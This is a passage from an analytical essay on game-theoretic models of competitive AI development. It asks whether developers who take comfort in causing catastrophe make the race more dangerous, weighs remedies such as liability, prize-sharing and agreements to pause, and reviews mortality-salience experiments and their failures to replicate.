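These numbers are easier to judge as choices between gambles. A leader with an *a* of 0.1 would be indifferent between causing a disaster himself for certain and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of winning safely and a 90% chance that his rival causes the disaster. He and his family would die in either disaster, so an *a* of 0.1 puts a lot of weight on who causes it. If *a* is only 0.01, the risk in the example rises from 20% to about 21%.

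The effect also depends on the race already being dangerous. If *μ* is 1.2, two ordinary teams take every precaution, and they continue to do so until *a* exceeds roughly 0.17. A leader who prefers success to disaster has no reason to be careless when it gains him little.

### One proud leader

The claim is usually about some leaders and not all of them, so it's worth working out what happens when only one of the two teams finds any comfort in its own disasters. The teams now choose different safety levels, *x* for the proud team and *y* for the ordinary one. If *g* is the gap *y* − *x*, the proud team wins with probability *P* = 1/2 + *g*/*μ* − *g*²/(2*μ*²), and a tiny cut in safety by either team raises its own chance of winning at a rate of *f* = (*μ* − *g*)/*μ*². The two conditions are

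*f* × [*x* + (1 − *x*)*a* − (1 − *e*)*y*] = *P*(1 − *a*) for the proud team, and

*f* × [*y* − (1 − *e*)*x*] = 1 − *P* for the ordinary one.

With *a* at 0.1 and everything else as in the example, a numerical solution gives safety levels of about 0.74 for the proud team and 0.76 for its ordinary rival. The rival would have chosen 0.80 against a team like itself. The risk of disaster is about 25%.

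The ordinary team lowers its safety even though its feelings about disaster haven't changed. Losing has become worse for it because a winning rival is now less likely to succeed. It is also slightly less likely to win, so its precautions matter less often. In the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, democracies respond to autocracies in much the same way. Someone who saw only the safety levels would see two teams behaving almost alike, and could easily conclude that both leaders were vain or that neither was.

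Fear of infamy has the opposite effect, because it puts the utility of a leader's own disaster below 0. If both teams rate it at −0.1, safety rises to 0.9 and the risk falls to 10%. If only one team does, it chooses a safety level of about 0.87, its rival raises its own to about 0.86, and the risk is around 13%. So one team's caution also makes its rival more cautious, at least where a disaster would leave survivors.

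*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), includes a comparable case, in which an accident mainly harms the state that caused it. Competition still leads states to take risks in this case, but they no longer have a reason to hurry to act before a reckless rival does.

Reducing enmity can also offset the risk that pride adds. If both teams have an *a* of 0.1, lowering their enmity from 0.5 to 0.425 brings the risk back down to 20%. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest doing this by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A regulator could try any of these without knowing how the leaders privately feel about death and fame.

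### Luck, and falling behind

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu and his colleagues replace this with a contest that leaves room for luck. If two teams' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that team 1 wins is

exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At an *m* of 0 the winner is a coin toss. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and at 50 it gives more than 99%. As *m* grows without limit, the contest turns into the one Armstrong and his colleagues described.

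Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a team win. It also affects whether public information is riskier than private. In the main illustration, where *μ* is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is riskier when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. With public information, teams that are far apart can see that competing hard is pointless, but closely matched teams can see that a small sacrifice of safety could win the race. When luck plays a large part, a small sacrifice no longer helps much, and closely matched teams quickly become more careful.

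Emery-Xu and his colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By the time it discovered the mistake, in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Luck should also limit the harm pride can do. If chance alone decided the race, even a very vain leader who preferred success to disaster would take every precaution, because carelessness would make disaster more likely without improving his chance of winning. Pride is most dangerous late in a close race, when everyone can see what remains to be done and a few weeks might decide the winner.

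The original model also leaves out time, since each team chooses a safety level once and keeps it. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objects that a lab's leaders might invest much more in safety once they believed their current work could kill everyone. Such a change would weaken the argument that teams become more dangerous as they learn about their own progress.

Stafford and colleagues do include time in their model. Two states learn as they go, and each can use a risky version of the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that is behind usually waits if enmity is moderate. If enmity is high and its cruder technology has a fair chance of working, it gambles, which can make the race more dangerous than one between equals. A general indifference to disaster acts like extra enmity in this model too, so it would do the most damage in a company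 that was behind but still had a chance.

Two other simplifications directly affect the claim about pride. The original model assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and his colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous, and find less safety overall, because each side bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. In such a race it may be unclear who caused a disaster, which would give a proud leader less to be proud of. The original model also assumes that each extra unit of safety takes away one unit of speed. A 2023 essay in TIME lists how much safety is gained by going slower among the factors that could change the nature of the race. If slowing down added very little safety, a leader might rush without being vain or hostile.

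### Better options than racing

The teams in the original model can't talk, make a deal or stay out of the race. According to an AI-generated abstract of his unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies that can do these things are unlikely to reach an equilibrium with very little safety, because every party has better alternatives. For example, they could choose at random who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

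The worked example supports him. In the ordinary race there is no disaster 80% of the time, and each team succeeds in half of those cases and its rival in the other half, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If the teams tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, the winner could take every precaution, and each team's expected utility before the toss would be 0.75. Proud leaders would gain even more from the toss. When both have an *a* of 0.1, racing is worth only about 0.5 to each, and when *a* is 0.3 it is worth 0.15. They cause more of the disasters they mind less, but still mind, and lose many more of the successes they wanted. By their own standards, they would be better off if neither were proud.

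After the toss, the team that drops out has a reason to cheat. It expects a payoff of 0.5, because its rival will succeed. If it quietly re-entered the race with full precautions, it would have an even chance of winning and would expect 0.75. Such an agreement therefore needs a way to catch and punish cheating. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) argues that recklessness is a robust outcome even among players who would lose far more from being wiped out than they could gain by winning.

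A deal that makes losing less painful may be easier to keep. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) analyse a clause under which firms promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. The promise binds only if every firm signs. Suppose both firms in the example pledge half, and value a sum given to good causes at 80% of the same sum kept. The winner's utility falls from 1 to 0.9, but the loser's rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Effective enmity drops to about 0.28, low enough for both firms to take every precaution, and each firm's expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.775. Both would still take every precaution if they rated their own disasters at 0.1. Bova and his colleagues find that firms have most to gain from the clause when the race is most dangerous. They also recognise that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its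 promise.

The simplest alternative is for nobody to build. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers two sides that can each build or pause. If both pause, they get 0. If only one builds, the builder gains *W* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *D* with probability *q*. Building alone is therefore worse on average than pausing when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. A mutual pause can then last as long as each side trusts the other to keep to it.

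Pride and hostility are no longer interchangeable in this game. The threshold depends on how much a side would mind causing the disaster itself, but not on how much it would hate to lose, because nobody loses while both are pausing. If a leader found enough consolation in causing the disaster himself to think it only four times as bad as winning is good, he would keep to a pause only if he put the risk above 20%. So if both sides believed the risk was 15%, two bitter enemies who each thought causing the disaster nine times as bad as winning is good could hold to a pause, while two friendly rivals who each thought it four times as bad could not.

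## When everyone suffers the catastrophe, which differences matter

The harm a leader's indifference to catastrophe can do depends partly on whether he expects a rival to build the same dangerous system anyway. Tan assumes that he does, in a model of two developers who are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the mental work humans can. Each must decide when to deploy. Waiting allows more time for safety research but gives the other developer a chance to go first.

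### A loss that cancels out

Let *V* be the value of an AGI that works as intended, *π* the probability that it does, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* what each developer loses in a catastrophe. A share *S* of the value goes to whoever comes second. The developer that deploys first expects

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the other expects

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

A developer deploys when going first is worth more than coming second. The expected loss, (1 − *π*)*D*, is in both lines, so it vanishes when we subtract one from the other. Both developers are therefore willing to deploy once *V* reaches

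*I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Suppose second place is worth nothing, the AGI has an 80% chance of working, deploying it lowers a developer's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe lowers each developer's payoff by 100. The threshold is 12.5, and it would still be 12.5 if a catastrophe lowered each payoff by 1,000. Tan argues that this also holds with more than two developers.

A developer with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would wait until *V* reached [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*], which is 37.5 in the example. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because rivals deploy there even though each expects a loss. If *V* is 20, going first is worth −14 and coming second is worth −20, so each hurries to go first, even though both would have 0 if neither deployed.

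The suicide region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. If *D* is 200, it stretches from 12.5 to 62.5. Developers still deploy at the same point, but more of their deployments are not worth the risk. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightened everyone, would slow the race by itself.

### Unequal losses

Tan assumes that both developers lose the same amount, and he leaves other cases to future research, so the extension that follows is not his. Let *D*₁ be what a developer loses in a catastrophe of its own making, and *D*₂ what it loses in one that its rival causes. The threshold becomes

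[*I* + (1 − *π*)(*D*₁ − *D*₂)]/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Only the difference between the two losses matters. If a developer cares half as much about every catastrophe, so that both losses fall from 100 to 50, its threshold stays at 12.5. If it cares less only about catastrophes it causes, and *D*₁ falls to 80, the threshold drops to 7.5. If it fears blame and *D*₁ rises to 120, the threshold rises to 17.5.

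Pride lowers the threshold most for the most dangerous AGIs, which are also the ones that most need more work. A *D*₁ of 80 lowers the threshold only from about 10.5 to 9.5 if the AGI has a 95% chance of working, but from 20 to 0 if it has a 50% chance.

A proud developer becomes willing to deploy at the threshold of 7.5, but it may deploy later. If it knew that its rival was an ordinary developer who would wait until 12.5, it could wait almost that long too, while the value of the prize and the chance of success kept rising. One proud leader might therefore change little, but two would change more, because neither could count on the other to wait.

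### Fear that looks like pride

The saviour premium, the extra pull on a developer that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, makes pride hard to detect. If *π*₁ is the developer's estimate of its own chance of success and *π*₂ its estimate of the rival's, and second place is worth nothing, Tan's threshold is

[*I* − *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂)]/*π*₁.

In the example, a developer that gives itself an 80% chance and its rival 75% will deploy at 6.25. A developer that thought the chances were equal would also deploy at 6.25 if pride made it mind its own catastrophes 25% less than its rival's. A five-point difference in confidence therefore has the same effect as considerable pride. Such confidence is probably common. Tan notes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have each justified competing by suggesting that their own company would handle AGI better than others.

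The premium grows with the fear of catastrophe, so a would-be saviour that cares less about every catastrophe is slower to deploy. If it cares half as much, its threshold rises from 6.25 to about 9.4.

If an inspector showed that the rival was just as careful, a developer that wanted to save people from a careless rival would lose its extra reason to hurry, but one motivated by pride would not.

### If the rival might wait

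The loss cancels out only because each developer assumes the other will deploy. Tan defends this assumption as a description of a race already under way. But a developer might think its rival could be persuaded to stop, or might fail for other reasons.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys an equally risky AGI if the developer holds back. Waiting then exposes the developer to only a fraction *q* of the danger, and with nothing for second place the threshold is

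[*I* + (1 − *π*)(*D*₁ − *qD*₂)]/*π*.

The table gives the results for the same example.

| Developer's attitude to catastrophe | Rival certain to deploy | Even chance | Rival certain to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: loses 100 whoever causes it | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Indifferent: loses 50 whoever causes it | 12.5 | 18.75 | 25 |
| Proud: loses 80 if it causes it, 100 if the rival does | 7.5 | 20 | 32.5 |
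| Afraid of blame: loses 120 if it causes it, 100 if the rival does | 17.5 | 30 | 42.5 |

Pride lowers the threshold by 5 in every column. Indifference has no effect when the rival is certain to deploy, but lowers the threshold by a third when the rival is certain to wait. A developer that believes its own restraint would save lives has a reason to hold back, and indifference weakens that reason.

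A developer's beliefs about its rival matter more here than its pride. An ordinary developer that is certain its rival will deploy has a lower threshold for deploying than a proud one that thinks the chance is 50%. Harris says AI leaders believe that somebody will build the system anyway, and that belief alone could therefore explain most of their haste.

### Matching the most reckless player

In Tan's model, developers choose only when to deploy. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets players choose how tightly to restrict their technology. General indifference does a lot of harm in that model.

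Each of *N* players picks a level of looseness, *x*. A catastrophe happens if anyone's *x* reaches a threshold that nobody knows, so the risk depends on the loosest player's choice. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and each player's chance of winning is their own *x*^α divided by the sum of everybody's *x*^α. The exponent α measures how much an advantage counts. When α is 0, everyone has the same chance of winning, and when it is very high, the player with the highest *x*, and so the strongest technology, almost always wins. A catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone, losing is worth 0 and winning is worth *v*, so *v* is the size of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe.

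In any equilibrium without random choices, all the players have equally loose restrictions. The loosest player sets the risk for everyone, so a stricter player gives up some of its chance of winning without reducing the risk, and does better by loosening its restrictions to match. So a player who would accept only a tiny risk of ending the world, as the physicist Arthur Compton said of himself during the atomic bomb project, can't hold the others to that limit by keeping to it himself.

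The most reckless player, meaning the one with the highest *v*, determines how loose everyone is. A level *x* short of total recklessness can last only if

[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] × α*v*/(1 + *v*/*N*) ≤ *ε*(*x*),

where *v* is the most reckless player's prize. The left side measures the temptation to loosen a little more. On the right is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when *x* rises by 1%. Polborn gives the example of a 1% loosening that cuts the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%. That is a fall of 2% in the chance itself, so the elasticity is 2.

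If two players have an α of 1 and both value the prize at half of what they would lose in a catastrophe, the left side is 0.10. If one of them then minds catastrophe half as much, so that the prize is worth as much to it as the loss, the left side rises to about 0.17, and the players keep loosening until the elasticity is that high. If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, as in Polborn's numerical example, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium goes from 9% to 14%. The other player faces the same increase, although its feelings haven't changed.

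Indifference to catastrophe matters in Polborn's contest because loosening adds to the total danger. In Tan's race, someone will deploy a system of the same quality whatever a developer does, so the developer's choice decides only who deploys. In Polborn's contest, a player that goes further than the rest may cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Polborn doesn't ask whether players care who causes a catastrophe, but it would make little difference in this case, because the reckless player would cause all the extra catastrophes itself. A player that takes pride in its own disasters would therefore be as dangerous as one that is indifferent to all disasters.

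Fear of infamy gives much less protection. If one of the two players became twice as averse to catastrophe, the other would still determine the level of risk, which would stay at 9%. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, where only the winner can cause a disaster, one player's caution makes the rival more cautious. But in Polborn's model every player releases something, and any one of them can cause the catastrophe.

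Polborn's other results limit what we can conclude about personalities. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium in his model, even among frightened players, because nobody can make the world safer alone. The figures of 9% and 14% assume that the players settle on the safest equilibrium. How decisive the contest is also matters more than the change in attitude. With the original prize of 0.5, raising decisiveness (α) from 1 to 3 brings the risk to 23%, and if α is high enough, everyone abandons all restrictions however small the prize. If loosening restrictions costs money, players who care much less about winning may stay stricter than the rest.

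Adding competitors slightly reduces the risk in this model, because a small advantage is less likely to beat several rivals than one. With three players who each have a *v* of 0.5, the risk is 8.7%. But this assumes that no newcomer is more reckless than the most reckless existing player, and any newcomer might be. A third player with a *v* of 1 would bring the risk to 14%.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find, less reassuringly, that risk rises when the industry splits into more firms. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and with more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed. They also find that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve AGI. This resembles Tan's suicide region, and it also arises without unusual motives.

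### Agreements to hold back

If restraint can make a difference, can rivals keep it up when one of them is less afraid? In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study two countries that have not yet decided to race. Each chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a benefit, *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, *x*, of finishing first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss, *c*, which stands for risks such as losing control of the AGI.

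Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an average gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the loss is larger, mutual restraint is stable because neither country benefits from accelerating alone. Mutual acceleration is stable too, so the countries still have to trust each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma.

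Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 24. If both countries put the cost at 30, they can both hold back. If one puts the cost at 20, it will accelerate whatever its rival does. The rival then has to bear the cost anyway, and does best to accelerate as well. This is Tan's cancellation again, but here it happens because one country fears the catastrophe less. That country also does worse by its own standards, because it ends up with 40 instead of the 60 it would have had if both had held back.

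A bigger change in attitude can do less harm than a smaller one. If one country's estimate of the loss fell from 60 to 30, nothing would happen, because 30 is still above the threshold of 24. The effect depends on which side of that threshold a player is on, so we can't tell from a leader's attitude alone whether he would wreck an agreement.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game in which AGI may arrive in any round and each country can see what the other did in the previous round. Each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other does so once. If accelerating makes no difference to profits before AGI arrives, restraint requires only that *c* be larger than the gain from accelerating alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. When that chance is 10%, *c* has to be above 2.4, so even the country that puts *c* at 20 will hold back. When the chance is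 90%, *c* has to be above 21.6, so that country will break the agreement.

A leader who cares less about catastrophe might therefore cooperate for years and defect near the end, so his cooperation while AGI is far away would be weak evidence of what he would do later. The threat also works only if the countries can detect cheating, and Abraham and colleagues stress the need to verify what each side is doing.

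### Pacing, secrecy and suspicion

Amodei's call for companies to slow down together led Fudenberg and Koh to ask, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when firms would do so without government intervention. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (top speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety research.

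The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. Let *u* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and *w* the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*u* − *w*), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*u*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these limits, either can happen. When *g* is 0.5, *u* is 2 and *w* is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

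Suppose one firm is less fearful because it finds enough consolation in a disaster to feel that it has lost only 80% of the value of its future profits. It will then behave as if the hazard were a fifth lower than it is. If the true hazard is 0.55, this firm acts as if it were 0.44, which is below the lower limit, so it races. Its rival would prefer to pace, but its best response to a firm that always races is to race too. If the true hazard is 0.8, the less fearful firm acts as if it were 0.64, and both firms can still pace themselves.

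So a small consolation destroys cooperation only when cooperation was already fragile. This changes if the firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between when a firm develops a model and when its rival finds out. A firm that cheats can use the delay to build up a lead, and in the middle range the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

The less fearful firm needs closer watching. A 20% consolation cuts the longest tolerable delay by almost two-thirds if the hazard is a constant 0.8 whenever AI is ahead of safety research and the firms discount the future as in Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay by tracking models before their release. Such access would help whatever the firms' leaders secretly felt, and most if one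 of them was unusually unafraid.

Suspicion can do harm even if nobody is proud or indifferent. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a type that never stops. A firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a delay. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would stop if they knew the other was willing to.

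The more dangerous the race, the less a firm needs to trust its rival to gain from stopping first. In one of the paper's numerical examples, if we take the unit of time to be a year and assume that news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average, the chance of disaster is 63% in each year of racing. A firm then gains from stopping first if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival is sensible and will follow. If the yearly chance of disaster were 45% and everything else stayed the same, that threshold would be 38%.

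When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first is easier because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But arranging to stop together can be harder, since each firm is tempted to keep going until it learns that the other has actually stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, better monitoring may first destroy cooperation, then restore it as monitoring improves further.

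These results imply that if AI companies came to believe Harris's claim that their competitors' leaders would take comfort in catastrophe, the companies would have less reason to stop first, even if the claim were false.

### Liability and shared prizes

Tan proposes two remedies, and both could offset pride as well as ordinary competition. One is a private liability, *P*, that falls only on the developer that deploys. Because the other developer doesn't share it, it doesn't cancel out, and the threshold becomes

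[*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*]/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Pride enters the calculation in the same way as liability, but with the opposite sign. In the first example, where a developer minded its own catastrophe 20 less than its rival's, a liability of 20 would raise its threshold from 7.5 back to 12.5. That would only restore the ordinary race, which is still too fast, since a planner who looked after both developers would wait until *V* reached 62.5. To make an ordinary developer wait that long, the liability has to be 200, which is twice the loss from a catastrophe. For the proud developer, it has to be 220.

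No court could collect such a debt after human extinction. Tan therefore wants developers to pay a deposit in advance and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. But his formula counts the deposit as lost only when the AGI fails. If deploying without a certificate always forfeits the deposit, a much smaller one is enough. In the example, a deposit of 4, or 40% of the cost of deployment, would then offset the pride.

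The threat of losing money may do little to counter the motives Harris describes. A founder who expects either to dominate the world economy or to die will not care much about a deposit, and Tan accepts that a developer might forfeit one in exchange for total dominance. The founder's investors and lenders may care more, because they would lose the money and few of them would get any credit for ending human history. Liability could therefore lead them to restrain a proud founder even if it did not deter him directly.

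Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, so that losing is less bad. If the loser gets a fifth of the value, the proud developer's threshold again rises from 7.5 to 12.5. In Polborn's contest, the risk rises from 9% to 14% when one of the two players comes to mind catastrophe half as much, and the same share brings it back to 9%. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues, the less fearful country will hold back again if the winner promises the loser 7 of its 100.

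The loser's share of the profits has to be 40% for ordinary developers to wait as long as the planner would, and 44% for proud ones. An even split removes any financial reason to go first, so an ordinary developer would never deploy just to beat its rival. But the first to deploy would still get the credit. If a developer minded a catastrophe it caused less than half as much as one its rival caused, it would still want to go first after an even split, because the comfort of knowing that it, and not its rival, had caused the disaster would be worth more to it than the cost of deployment.

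A preference this extreme is hard to believe, and for milder ones Tan's remedies work better together. He expects monitoring to calm the race while AGI is still far off but to cause a final rush near the end, when a developer that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system. A guaranteed share of the prize would make losing easier to accept then.

If a disaster would leave survivors, fear of infamy works like Tan's liability. A developer who finds causing a catastrophe 20 units worse than suffering one caused by someone else has the same threshold as an ordinary developer with a liability of 20. Courts and governments would also exist to punish those responsible. If the risk is extinction, a regulator would have to rely on measures that take effect before deployment, such as deposits, inspections and binding promises to share the prize.

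## Experiments that remind people of death

The race models take a leader's pride as given. Psychologists have studied one possible source of that pride, awareness of death, in hundreds of experiments on whether people who have just thought about their own deaths care more about fame, status and the groups they belong to. Most of the experiments test terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon published in 1986 as a testable version of Ernest Becker's ideas. Their paper *Tales from the Crypt* describes two defences against the fear of death: a shared worldview, and the self-esteem people gain by living up to its standards.

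If the theory is right, people will sometimes protect their symbolic selves at the expense of their bodies. Harris's claim depends on something like this.

### The hypotheses and the writing task

Scott (2019), in *Awareness and Athanasia*, sets out the theory's three main hypotheses:

- The mortality salience hypothesis is that reminders of death make people defend their worldview more strongly and try harder to gain self-esteem.
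- The death-thought accessibility hypothesis is that an attack on someone's worldview or self-esteem brings death closer to mind. In one experiment, patriotic Canadians read an article that disparaged Canadian values and tastes, including hockey and poutine. They then completed more word fragments with words about death, such as turning "DE_ _" into "dead" and not "deer", than Canadians who had read a similar article about Australia.
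- The anxiety-buffering hypothesis is that self-esteem protects people from the fear of death. People who had just received very flattering feedback on their personalities were no more anxious after a graphic video about death than after a neutral one.

According to the theory, self-esteem measures how well a person is earning literal or symbolic immortality. Scott acknowledges that most experiments support this only indirectly, because self-esteem might just make people calmer in general.

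Most tests of the mortality salience hypothesis use the same short writing task. Experimenters randomly assign some participants to describe the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses in them, and what they think will happen to their bodies as they die and afterwards. The others answer the same questions about something else, often dental pain, which is unpleasant but not fatal. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task, such as reading a short story or filling in a mood questionnaire, because according to the theory, people push thoughts of death away at first and start to defend themselves symbolically only when this effort fades. Finally, the experimenters measure the outcome, usually how much participants like the author of an essay that praises or criticises their country.

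In one of the earliest and most famous experiments, reported in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (1989), Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues asked judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had written about death set an average of $455, and the others set an average of $50. The psychologists thought the first group was defending its moral values against someone who had violated them.

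### Fame, driving and self-esteem

Experiments on fame bear most directly on whether thoughts of death make people want a legacy. *Toward understanding the fame game* (Greenberg, Kosloff and colleagues, 2010) reports three. In the first, people who had thought about death reported a stronger desire for fame than people who had not. In the second, those who had thought about death were more interested in having a star named after them. In the third, they liked abstract art more if the experimenters attributed it to a celebrity.

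A named star, like a machine that outlived humanity, could end up with nobody left to admire it. But naming a star costs little and harms nobody, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept a disaster in exchange for a monument.

The best-known experiments on physical risk are about driving. *The impact of mortality salience on reckless driving* (Taubman-Ben-Ari, Florian and Mikulincer, 1999) reports four studies with 603 participants in total. The experimenters asked everyone how much driving mattered to their self-esteem, reminded half of them of death, and then measured either how recklessly they said they would drive or how fast they drove in a simulator. The reminder made people more reckless only if driving mattered to their self-esteem. In the fourth study, the experimenters told some participants that they drove well, and the effect disappeared for them.

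The theory predicts that reminders of death increase risk-taking only where taking risks is a source of self-esteem. On this account, a driver who is proud of his driving responds to the reminder by driving fast to bolster his self-esteem, even though speeding makes him more likely to die. Someone who takes no pride in driving gains no self-esteem from speeding, so the reminder gives him no reason to do it.

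Taubman-Ben-Ari and Findler later tested 206 young people in *Reckless driving and gender* and found the effect only among men who took pride in their driving. In *Does a threat appeal moderate reckless driving?*, the three psychologists who ran the 1999 experiments showed 109 people either a film about road trauma or a neutral one. Those who saw the trauma film said they would drive less recklessly, but drove faster in the simulator. If this result is reliable, how cautious people say they will be after a frightening warning may be a poor guide to what they do.

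Experiments on money are less relevant to the claim. People who had written about death gave higher estimates of their wealth in 15 years than other participants did, and they took more for themselves in a forest-management game. Taking more than one's share of a common resource somewhat resembles racing, but it shows greed rather than a willingness to risk one's life.

The theory behind the driving result can't predict how a reminder of death, such as an illness or a friend's funeral, would affect a particular AI leader unless we know what he is proud of and how secure he feels about it. If a founder's self-esteem depends on moving faster than his competitors and attempting what others think impossible, the reminder might lead him to take more risks with AI. A founder who prides himself on being the most careful developer should instead become more careful. And if praise removes the effect,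 the heads of leading AI companies should be less susceptible than most people, since they already receive a great deal of it.

Even if the driving effect is real, the drivers may have driven faster because they became more confident that they would not crash, not because they minded death less. In the race models, this would change the estimated probability of disaster, not the catastrophe payoff.

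Scott's experiments suggest that death reminders can change what people expect to happen. He asked Canadians how long Canada would continue to exist, and those who identified strongly with the country gave it a longer future after thinking about death. In a second study, strongly identified Americans did the same for the United States, but only if they had little belief in an afterlife. This fits the idea that people who count on living on through something need to believe it will last. A founder who hopes to live on through his company or humanity might become too optimistic about its survival. He could then take reckless risks even though he most wanted to avoid extinction, which would be a different failing from the one Harris describes.

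### A large effect in small studies

For years, the evidence that death reminders change people's attitudes looked very strong. In 2010 Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 experiments in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.35 between writing about death and the predicted response. This corresponds to a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations (written as *d*) between the death and control groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the death group would show more of the predicted response than one from the control group about 70% of the time.

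But the experiments were small, averaging 87 people, and some had only 17 (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023, *Not so terrifying after all?*). A meta-analysis of small studies can overestimate an effect if journals publish mainly those with statistically significant results. By chance, some small studies find a much larger difference than really exists, and these are the most likely to reach significance and be published. Researchers can also get significant results by analysing the same data in several ways and reporting the one that works.

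*Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019) found signs of publication bias in the literature behind the 2010 meta-analysis. The researchers also repeated a 2001 experiment in which people who had thought about death gave higher ratings to an essay on how humans differ from animals. They found no evidence of the effect in 128 volunteers.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) was the largest attempt to repeat a classic experiment, with about 2,200 participants in 21 American laboratories. It repeated a 1994 study in which Greenberg and his colleagues found that thinking about death strengthened Americans' preference for a pro-American essay writer over an anti-American one. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure developed with several of the original authors, while the others designed their own without expert help. The project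 was meant to test whether expert advice makes replications more successful, but it couldn't answer the question because neither group of laboratories found the effect. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested 101 Norwegian students in a laboratory and 784 Americans online. They published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. Writing about death did not increase patriotism in either experiment. The students also said how they would share an imaginary lottery prize. Sætrevik and Sjåstad reasoned from the theory that people reminded of death would give more to people outside their families, so that a wider circle would remember them. They found no support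 for this either, which is a small piece of evidence against a link between thoughts of death and the reputation legacy.

Treger and colleagues ran five studies, with between 103 and 230 people in each, to explore the causes of the basic effect, but could not produce the effect itself. The combined effect was close to zero, and in one study people who had written about death were significantly kinder to the author of an anti-American essay. Two of the studies repeated the bail question with members of the public. Those who had written about death set a higher average bail than the others in one study ($383 against $328) and a lower one in the other ($244 against $321). Neither difference was statistically significant.

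### The defenders' replies

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, objected in 2020 that *Many Labs 4* had not followed its own published plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each group at each laboratory, and many laboratories had fewer. When they analysed only the laboratories that met this standard, focusing on those that had used the expert-approved procedure, they found a significant effect in the direction the theory predicts. Some of their analyses also left out participants who were not white and American-born, or who did not identify strongly with the United States, because the original researchers expected the effect mainly among people who did.

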